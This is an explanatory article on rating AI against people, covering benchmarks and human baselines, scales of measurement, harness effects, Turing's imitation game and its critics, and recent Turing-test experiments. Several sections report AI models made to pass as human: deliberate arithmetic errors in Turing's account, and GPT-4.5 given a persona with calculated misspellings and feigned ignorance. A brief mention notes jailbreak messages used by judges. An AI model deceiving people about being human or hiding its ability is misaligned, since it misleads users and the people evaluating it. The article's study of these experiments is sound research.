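# Rating AI against people, from the Turing test to human-level scales

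## What it takes to rate a machine against people

Human-comparison scales rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing their performance with people's. Alan Turing proposed an early one in 1950, a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Researchers and developers now also use exam percentiles, ranked levels, IQ-style scores, the time a person would need for a task, and contests with paid professionals. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons appeal because people share an intuition about what humans can and cannot do, which helps policymakers and the public judge what AI might automate and what risks it brings. They also warn that a claim of "human-level" performance depends on the test and on the people who happened to take it.

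Often nobody has tested people on the tasks used to rate a machine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only 32.4% of them came with a comparison to a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

### Four choices behind every score

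Anyone who builds a scale for rating AI against people has to choose the tasks, the comparison group (the people whose performance defines "human-level"), the unit for reporting results, and the rule for combining many results into one verdict. For example, a hypothetical system might take a three-part test, with each part worth 100 points. The "median adult" in this example is someone who scores in the middle of the adult population on every part.

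| Part of the test | System | Median adult | Typical professional | Adults the system outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 90 | 40 | 80 | 80% |
| Bookkeeping | 70 | 50 | 85 | 60% |
| Reading floor plans | 20 | 75 | 90 | 1% |
| Average | 60 | 55 | 85 | 47% |

The system rates above human, by 60 to 55, when its points are averaged over all three parts and compared with the median adult's. Changing any one of these choices reverses the verdict, even though the system stays the same. Without the legal questions, the system averages 45 and the adult 62.5. Against professionals, it loses by 60 to 85. Measured by the percentage of adults outscored, the system averages 47% and the median adult is at 50%. If the system must match the adult on every part, its floor-plan score is enough to fail it.

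Real results differ in the same way. Romero and colleagues cite GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and leading models had reached 85 to 88%. They contrast it with an evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), in which the best agents reached only 50 to 70% of human performance.

Even a rating on a single task needs a rule for combining the results of repeated attempts, because an AI system may succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is about 98%. A customer-service department would care about the 42%, while a programmer who can test three solutions and keep the one that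 works may care about the 98%.

The comparison group needs as much care as the scoring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. These details are often missing or poor. Romero and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

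### What "human-level" can mean

"Human-level" often means matching the median adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on assessing artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that scores above the sample's median on an ability does at least as well as half the sample. Excluding adults with less schooling raises the bar a little above the median of the whole adult population.

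A second meaning takes trained workers as the standard. Two surveys of AI experts, in 2016 and 2022, asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts (2014), a project that collects evidence on AI progress, distinguishes a machine that matches a person at any cost from one that does so at a person's wage. Some standards are hard even for trained people to meet. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus counts a machine as equal to humans if it outscores at least two of three people on an exam. In the online discussion *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a physics graduate of a leading research university doubted they could pass it.

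The standard can also be the best individual, as when a program plays the world champion. This works in a sport with a champion, but for most abilities nobody knows who is best, and a sample of volunteers probably won't include that person. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, so their most demanding example uses the 99th percentile.

"Human-level" can also refer to all people's abilities taken together, a standard that no single person meets. AI Impacts observes that the first machine to be at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them, since its abilities would not all reach human level at once. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Artificial intelligence* describes a weaker standard, in which strengths may make up for weaknesses as long as the total is at least human. The entry leaves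 open how much of one ability should offset a lack of another. The choice between the two standards matters a great deal because a machine's abilities are uneven, which researchers call jaggedness.

Chess shows how far apart these bars can be. Players have an Elo rating, which rises and falls with their results against rated opponents. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for the average player, 2200 for a professional and 2882 for the highest human rating on record. A 1957 program may have played at beginner strength, although the evidence for its rating is weak. By 1984 the top machine on the Swedish computer-chess list, the Novag Super Constellation, was rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. That is above the average player but well below a strong amateur at, say, 2000,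 a level the machines on the list passed only later. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. According to AI Impacts, a program overtook him in rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851.

So for about 49 years the best chess programs were human-level, yet some people still played better. Programs kept improving after they passed the champion, and by July 2020 the top one had a rating of 3558. The time machines need to cross the human range varies by task, and the width of the range may vary too. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, but only three to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images.

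### Kinds of scale

A percentile is a norm-referenced scale, which ranks a result within a group. If the group changes, the percentile can change even when the test-taker's answers stay the same. A norm-referenced scale also can't show how far a result exceeds the best in the group. Once a chess program outranks every human, its percentile is the same whether its rating is 2902 or 3558.

A criterion-referenced scale rates someone by the difficulty of the tasks they can do, regardless of how others perform. Romero and colleagues give the example of how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, where someone who remembers seven scores seven. This score cannot be compared with level 3 on a reasoning scale without some further link between the two scales, and a newcomer cannot tell from the score alone whether most people would match it.

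A separate question is what arithmetic the numbers allow. The usual answer comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the operations needed to create them. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as labels, such as those on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds.

| Scale | What has meaning | Statistics it adds | Example |
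|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and ratios | Percentage variation | Length, duration |

A conclusion should hold under any legitimate change of scale. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as warm" holds only in Celsius. Equal differences stay equal on both scales. On an ordinal scale, even an average can mislead. Suppose one system reaches level 2 on two tests and another reaches levels 1 and 3. Both average 2. But if only the order of the levels matters, we could equally number them 1, 2 and 10, and the second system would then average 5.5 while the first stayed at 2.

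Stevens listed scales of intelligence among the ordinal ones, though he allowed that they are meant to approximate interval scales. A table based on his later work, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, puts raw test scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, the type that IQ tests report, under "interval" with a question mark. He did not want to forbid averaging such scores, since it often leads to useful results, but he warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. Some statisticians think the scheme does more harm than good. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply it neglect both the original criticisms and later advances in data analysis. The scheme seems best read as a warning about what an average assumes. The 47% in the invented example is an average of ranks,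 so it assumes that moving from the 1st to the 11th percentile counts as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

Task duration is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task. But a system that can do the four-hour task is not necessarily twice as capable as one that can do only the two-hour task.

### The success curve

Many of the better scales assume that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get harder. The standard formula is the S-shaped logistic curve:

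P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of success. Ability and difficulty are positions on the same scale, and *a* sets how steeply P falls as difficulty rises. If a system has ability 3 and *a* is 1, the exponent is zero on a task of difficulty 3, so P is 1/2. Ability is therefore the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time. P is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, on a task of difficulty 1 and about 12% on one of difficulty 5. If *a* is 2, these become about 98% and 2%. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary, as on an interval scale.

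Elo ratings work in much the same way, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. In the usual version, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an average player at 1500 should score about 98% against a beginner at 800. A player at the record human rating of 2882 should do almost as well against a professional at 2200.

Whether one curve can fit both people and machines has to be tested, since a task that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this objection but find enough evidence that humans and AI tend to make errors on the same tasks, given a good measure of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, success fell with difficulty along a standard logistic curve, and the same shape fits AI success against the time a task takes a person. The measure of difficulty matters because, if it has little to do with a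 system's failures, the formula will still produce an ability score, but that score will predict little.

The curve also explains floors and ceilings. If two systems with abilities of 6 and 8 answer 100 questions of difficulty 1, again with *a* at 1, they will average 99.3 and 99.9 correct answers. Chance can easily hide a gap that small, although harder questions would separate the systems clearly. This is a ceiling, the point above which a scale can no longer separate better performance from worse. A floor is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where a test far too hard for two systems gives both a score near zero, however much they differ. Scores on one benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, have recently come close to both ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 0.4% for GPT-5.5.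 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model reached 99.9% in one of the two main setups.

### What the test actually measures

A well-made scale is of little use if its tasks measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. They check whether the tasks cover the whole ability, whether scores predict performance elsewhere, and whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability and differ from tests of something else. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

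Exams written for people can be misleading when used to test machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz measures memory in a person without a phone, but Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system with internet access may show only that it can search.

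Tools are part of the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, handles its memory and passes on its actions. A model needs at least some of this software to take a test, so Anthropic describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together. The harness can have a large effect on the score. On ARC-AGI-3, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

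GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. Journalists then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had made this mistake too. A plain, shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while a company's own harness is closer to what its customers use. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

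Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how its parts fit together and because a stripped-down model would perform differently from the product people use. But they require that the people in the human baseline get the same tools as the AI. That condition is easy to break. For example, ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code, which the human testers could not do.

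## Turing's imitation game as a proposed measure

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a question about a game. To answer the original question, he would have needed to define "machine" and "think", and basing those definitions on everyday usage would have meant settling the question by opinion poll.

In Turing's game, a man (A) and a woman (B) exchange typed messages with an interrogator (C), who sits in another room and has to work out which of them is the woman. A tries to mislead C, while B tries to help. Turing then gave A's part to a machine and asked whether C would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave B's part to a man. Most descriptions now use a simpler version, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

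Turing's original wording includes a human baseline: how often interrogators mistake the man for the woman. If they did so in 40% of games, a machine taking the man's place would do well if it fooled them in 40% of its games. Turing gave no figure for this baseline.

Turing recognised that the game was weighted against the machine. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. On his account, success in the game counts in a machine's favour even though failure proves little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes success as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking.

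Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

### From forecast to pass mark

If the interrogator is right 70% of the time, the machine succeeds 30% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the interrogator can still tell the two players apart fairly well. Turing's fifty-year forecast therefore predicted only partial success by the year 2000. According to the Open Encyclopedia, he said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, which makes little sense if the earlier forecast had defined a pass.

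Turing's forecast became a rule after people began to hold contests. In 1991 the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner started an annual prize for chatbots, with an award for the year's best program even if it came nowhere near passing. *PC Therapist*, written by a psychology graduate turned programmer, won the first three contests (Gonçalves, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025). The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, called the contests a "truncated" version of the test in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008). Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged Loebner in 1995 to withdraw the prize.

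The threshold appeared in the publicity for a different event, which the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges each held five pairs of five-minute conversations, with one person and one program in each pair. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) stated that a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. One of the five programs, Eugene Goostman, convinced 10 of the 30 judges, or 33%, and the university announced that a computer had passed the test for the first time. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) repeated the rule and some of the criticism.

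With one fewer judge convinced, the program would have scored nine out of thirty, or exactly 30%. With so few judges, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The program had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, according to the event blog's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, so the milestone reflected a gain of about four percentage points in two years.

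Goostman also played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age could claim to know anything, but that it would be reasonable for him not to know everything. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan objected that the persona bent the rules and that Turing had never set a 30% threshold. He added that the program PARRY would have passed by this standard in 1972, when 48% of psychiatrists mistook it for a person with schizophrenia.

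### Four objections

If someone ran the game properly, with many skilled judges and long conversations, people might use the result as evidence that the machine thinks, or use the machine's success rate to measure its ability. The best-known objections apply differently to these two uses.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person answers written questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers, so Searle concluded that a computer does not understand a language merely by running a program. Some philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the person and the rule book together. Turing had already answered a similar complaint from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wanted proof that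 a machine felt something when it wrote a sonnet. Turing replied that, by that standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks.

This reply works only if behaviour is our sole reason for believing that other people think. We also know that they have brains and childhoods like ours, and neither fact supports the same belief about a machine. Searle's argument therefore makes a pass weaker evidence of thought, but not worthless. It does not affect the game's use as a scale of ability, because the room answers Chinese questions equally well whether or not anything in it understands them.

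In 1981, Ned Block objected to the test by describing a machine that looks up every reply in a stored table, with an entry for each possible course of the conversation. It could match any person's answers, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, group this argument with Searle's as claims that an unintelligent system could pass. Block's machine shows that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, but nobody could build it. If the interrogator had only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, five exchanges would require 10¹⁵ entries and fifty would require 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a more realistic estimate for fifty exchanges of about 10²²²⁷⁸. It also notes that this defence of the test is incomplete,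 because ruling out a complete table does not rule out every other way of faking intelligence. Goostman's stock replies were one such way, and they fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. Block's argument, too, is about evidence of thought. It supports making the conversations long, but does not cast doubt on whether a machine that sustains them has the ability to do so.

Robert French argued in 1990 that the test was too hard because it would detect only culturally human intelligence and miss every other kind. An interrogator could ask whether "Flugly" is a good name for a teddy bear or "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, or whether a pen would work better as a weapon than a grand piano would as a wheelbarrow. People answer such questions from half-conscious associations built up over a lifetime, and French argued that a machine would need a human kind of mind and upbringing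 to answer as they do.

Some of French's examples are shaky. The Stanford entry records one contributor's view that "Flugly" is a dreadful name for a teddy bear, because it resembles a rude word from the contributor's student days. Few interrogators would think of such questions, and a machine that learns might pick up the associations. Gonçalves argues that language models have mastered human language from patterns of use, which makes French's "never" hard to maintain. French's point about measurement still holds. He does not dispute that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he shows that one could fail for reasons unrelated to how well it reasons, which is a fault in a scale of ability.

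In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected that the test makes imitating people the goal of research. They also objected that it tests for the absence of a difference, which is hard to establish because a better judge might have found one. Their third objection was that it can detect only complete success. They pointed out that a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of his remarks would nearly always lose the original game.

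Part of this criticism is overstated, because researchers can report success rates instead of a verdict, and judges can state how sure they are. The Open Encyclopedia suggests varying the difficulty by changing the human player's age or command of the language, though it says nobody knows whether that would help research advance from simple chatbots to human-level AI. But none of these adjustments answers the complaint about imitation, which is about what the score measures.

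### Why the game makes a poor scale

A scale needs a unit, and the game has none. The share of judges that a machine deceives depends on how long they talk, how skilled they are, how well the human player performs and how many games they play. Turing fixed none of these except in his forecast. PARRY's 48% and Goostman's 33% came from different judges with different tasks, so they do not show which program was better or by how much. Researchers could make percentages comparable by agreeing on a standard conversation length and panel of judges, as testers do for other exams, but they still could not say what a machine at 40% can do that one at 30% cannot.

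The scale also cannot measure further gains in ability once judges do no better than chance at telling the machine from the person. A machine can score above 50% only if judges find it more convincingly human than the actual person, which would not mean it is more capable.

A machine that surpasses people has to hide it to do well in the imitation game. Turing expected interrogators to set arithmetic problems and wrote that the machine would make deliberate mistakes to confuse them. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not mention the error, but a successful player might give such an answer. A top chess program would also have to play far below its strength to pass for an average player. A gain in ability should never lower the score on a sound scale, but a machine that openly shows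 such a gain can lose this game.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing wanted to investigate normal intelligence, the kind most people have, and that normal people make mistakes. A machine would have to make the mistakes people usually make, so misspelling words at random would not make it resemble a person. Kabbach calls the pursuit of correct and exceptional performance "artificial smartness", and expected language models to fail the test because their makers pursue this instead of normal intelligence. Experiments in which judges took such models for people count against that prediction, but they don't refute his account of what the test was meant to measure, because someone can instruct a capable model to write like an ordinary person.

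He also reads the "average interrogator" statistically, as the combined judgement of many people rather than as one typical person. An average of 70% correct could come from a hundred judges who are each right 70% of the time, or from forty who are always right and sixty who guess. In the second case, the machine has a flaw that some people can reliably find but that the average does not show.

What counts as normal in the game also depends on the participants. Judges go by what seems normal to them, so they and the human players need a shared culture. The players may also act out their idea of a normal person instead of behaving as usual. In the terms used for other scales, the comparison group is the people who took part, behaving as they thought the game required.

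### What the game was for

Gonçalves thinks criticism of this kind misunderstands Turing's purpose. Turing's paper takes a little over three pages to propose the game, six to explain digital computers, and more than eighteen to answer objections and sketch a machine that learns. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment that serves this larger argument. Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, read it the same way and never planned to run it.

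Hayes and Ford treated the several versions of the game as careless design, while Gonçalves explains them as concessions to particular critics. Turing had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence, and in 1948 he described a game in which a person plays both a chess program and a human and tries to tell them apart. Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it follows rules, and demanded a test of language. Jefferson had also imagined a real turtle exposing a mechanical one, arguing that sex hormones shape behaviour. The version of the game in which a man imitates a woman seems to be Turing's answer to Jefferson's argument.

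This history helps explain the different versions, but Turing also thought of the game as something people could play. He suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, and he wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Gonçalves takes "the experiment" to mean building a machine that learns well enough to answer unrestricted questions. This reading fits the last part of Turing's paper, but his proposal still included interrogators.

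Gonçalves is more persuasive when he argues that a machine built specially to pass the test would not qualify. Turing had in mind a project of fifty years, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum finished ELIZA, a chatbot with scripted psychological prompts, in 1966, about four years after he first wrote on how to make a computer appear intelligent. In a 1951 lecture, Turing also called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that the machine grew into a form decided in advance. His 1950 paper fits this reading less neatly, because it describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes calculated errors, and only later suggests that ordinary fallibility would come naturally from learning.

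Open questioning is the feature most worth keeping. An interrogator can move from poetry to arithmetic to politics and press on any answer that sounds weak. Turing compared this to an oral examination and invented one about a Shakespeare sonnet. The examiner asks why the poet chose a summer's day over a spring day, then why not a winter's day, then whether Christmas isn't a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate who had memorised a commentary would soon run out of answers. A fixed list of questions can't follow up on answers, and it can leak into a model's training data.

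However, ordinary judges make little use of this freedom. In recent games between people and language models, only 3% of conversations included logic or mathematics, and fewer than 6% included other questions of general knowledge. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and proposes a different kind of judge.

### A version without people

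Turing himself briefly considered a game in which a computer imitates another machine. Mitropolsky and colleagues extend this to any two agents that can exchange messages. Agent B acts as the judge and talks to an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is agent A with instructions to imitate B. A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if

P(B judges correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

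where ε is a small allowance above chance. When B is a person and A a machine, this is roughly Turing's game. When both are machines, the human reference disappears.

The relation would rank agents if it were transitive, meaning that A ≥ B and B ≥ C together implied A ≥ C. An agent that can imitate everything B does can also imitate B's imitation of C, but A has only shown that it can satisfy B's questions, and C may ask others. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive, with some loss of precision, under conditions that include B sometimes asking its partner to imitate C. If B does this in one game out of ten, an advantage of one percentage point in judging A can grow to ten points further along the chain.

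Nine language models available in April 2026 played the game in 2,160 trials. With ε at zero, the relation was just under 60% transitive. Each model therefore also received a Turing score, the average of its success as an imitator and its success as a judge against the other eight.

| Model | Success as imitator | Success as judge | Turing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
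| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |

The order matches that of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking based on ordinary benchmarks, except that two pairs of neighbouring models are swapped. This is some evidence that success in imitation games correlates with general ability, at least among models of one period, although gaps of two points could easily be due to chance. The single score also hides the fact that GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator but barely better than random guessing as a judge.

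The new game eases the ceiling problem, because the judges can improve along with the players. Claude Opus was right about Gemini's imitation of it 40% of the time with one message and 90% with three or more. But French's difficulty returns in another form, because a judge could ask for a password that only its own copies know, and even the most capable imitator would fail. Gemini's imitation went from easy to detect to nearly undetectable when it could first talk to a copy of Claude Opus, so its earlier failures reflected unfamiliarity more than lack of ability. The judges relied heavily on such familiarity. Of the conversations that contained a question the researchers could classify, 88.5% included at least one about identity, style or similar signs, and only 7.2% tested knowledge or reasoning without any such question. However, most results stayed the same when the researchers banned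 questions about identity and style, which suggests that those cues don't fully explain them.

A Turing score still depends on which agents are in the pool, as a percentile depends on the group. Adding several weak models could raise Gemini's 76.9% even if Gemini stayed the same. The score also doesn't show whether Gemini is above or below human level, because no people took part. Including people would not settle the question, because a person asked to imitate Gemini would probably be too slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, which is the reason Turing gave in 1950 for why a person would fail to imitate a machine.

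## The experiment in which GPT-4.5 was taken for the human

The best-known recent version of Turing's game did use human judges. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) asked people to chat with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the human. One of the programs was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Judges chose it over the real human in 73% of games.

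The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment at the University of California San Diego and released their first results in March 2025. The journal PNAS published a longer version in May 2026, which added a study that gave judges 15 minutes instead of five.

### How the games worked

The first two studies had the same design. One used 126 psychology undergraduates and the other used 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw both conversations side by side and could send each contestant one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The programs paused before replying, with longer pauses for longer messages. After at most five minutes, the judge said which contestant they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. A typical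 conversation had eight messages, so most judges could ask each contestant only about four questions.

Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s. The language models all received a prompt, or written instructions, telling them to convince the judge they were human. The prompt also described the game and supplied recent news and local facts, such as the psychology courses on offer that term.

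In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also received a persona. The parts quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* told the model to spell badly, type mostly in lower case, answer in a word or two where possible and make no real effort to convince anyone. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models, so their results describe the best combinations they had found.

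The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose the program over the human. It covers 1,023 games.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
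| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

### What counted as a pass

If judges cannot tell a program from a person, the program should win about half its games. Jones and Bergen therefore counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning no further below than chance could easily explain. They registered this hypothesis in advance, so they could not choose a definition of passing to suit the results.

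Most experiments succeed by finding a difference, but under this rule a program passes when the experiment fails to find one. A small study is less likely to find a difference, so it is easier to pass. Without its persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games (42%) among the online workers. That was not significantly below half, but the same rate over twice as many games would have been. LLaMA won 45% of its 108 games among the undergraduates, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At 36%, judges would identify the machine nearly two times in three.

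A program can also pass because judges are careless. If every judge guessed at random, any program would win half its games, however bad it was. The experiment included ELIZA to check for this. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which shows that judges could detect a weak program in this setting. Since a random guess picks the program half the time, guesses could account for at most 46% of the verdicts in ELIZA's games, even if they produced all of its wins. Some judges instead chose ELIZA because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

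Guessing can move a win rate towards 50% but not above it, so GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't depend on the ELIZA check the way LLaMA's 56% does. GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which is more than the pass rule requires.

The 73% win rate is also odd for a test of whether judges can tell a program from a person, because a program exactly like a person would win 50%. A judge who knew about the 73% could do well by choosing whichever contestant seemed *less* human. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, so if both contestants were human, one may well seem more human than the other. They suggest that judges compare each contestant with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and that GPT-4.5 seemed more like the judges' idea of a person, and less like their idea of an AI, than most people did. If so, a model's win rate could shift quickly as people's ideas about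 AI change, even if the model stays the same.

The human contestants also had no coaching and were given no character to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, but nobody has tried this.

### The win rate as a scale

Scores on a scale for comparing models should depend mainly on the model. In these games, other factors affected the win rate at least as much as the model did. The Elo formula from chess allows a rough comparison of these effects.

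| Change | Win rate | Equivalent in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Giving GPT-4.5 the persona | 36% to 73% | 275 |
| Replacing LLaMA with GPT-4.5, both with the persona | 56% to 73% | 130 |
| Moving LLaMA, with the persona, from undergraduates to online workers | 45% to 65% | 140 |

So adding the persona raised the win rate about twice as much as changing the model did. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the pass, because every program needs some instructions, ELIZA's behaviour was also written by a person, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. That seems right as a defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human. But it doesn't justify using the win rate to rank models, since GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability without the persona (36%) as with it (73%).

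Even without a persona, the model was told that it was in a Turing test and what it had to achieve. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. This is a weakness, though few people would call it a lack of general ability.

GPT-4o's score is even harder to read as a measure of ability. It won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, although it can write essays and working code and ELIZA can't. GPT-4o was not given the persona in this experiment. In an earlier test, where it had a similar prompt that included a persona, judges took it for human 77% of the time. That test also used an easier format, in which each judge met only one contestant, so the format and the prompt may both have contributed to the difference.

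The gap between undergraduates and online workers is too large to be due to chance. Undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with nearly every other line of questioning, so their choice of questions explains little of the gap. Jones and Bergen think shared background may have helped, because a student could check whether a contestant knew the campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The participants also took turns as contestants, so LLaMA faced different human rivals as well as different judges in the two studies, and the undergraduates may have seemed more convincingly human to one another.

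### What the judges went by

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in half of all games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out jokes. They asked questions of knowledge or reasoning, including ones about current events, in only 12% of games. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how a contestant wrote (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%).

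Judges were most accurate when they used rarer approaches, such as typing nonsense words or something else strange, or trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. It isn't clear that these tricks caused the accuracy, because the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. A language model can easily answer a question about falling in love, for example, because its training data includes a great deal of writing on the subject.

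Interrogators took a lack of knowledge as a sign that a contestant was human, and verdicts that cited it were among the most accurate. Turing had expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, and the persona used the same tactic for spelling, punctuation and general knowledge.

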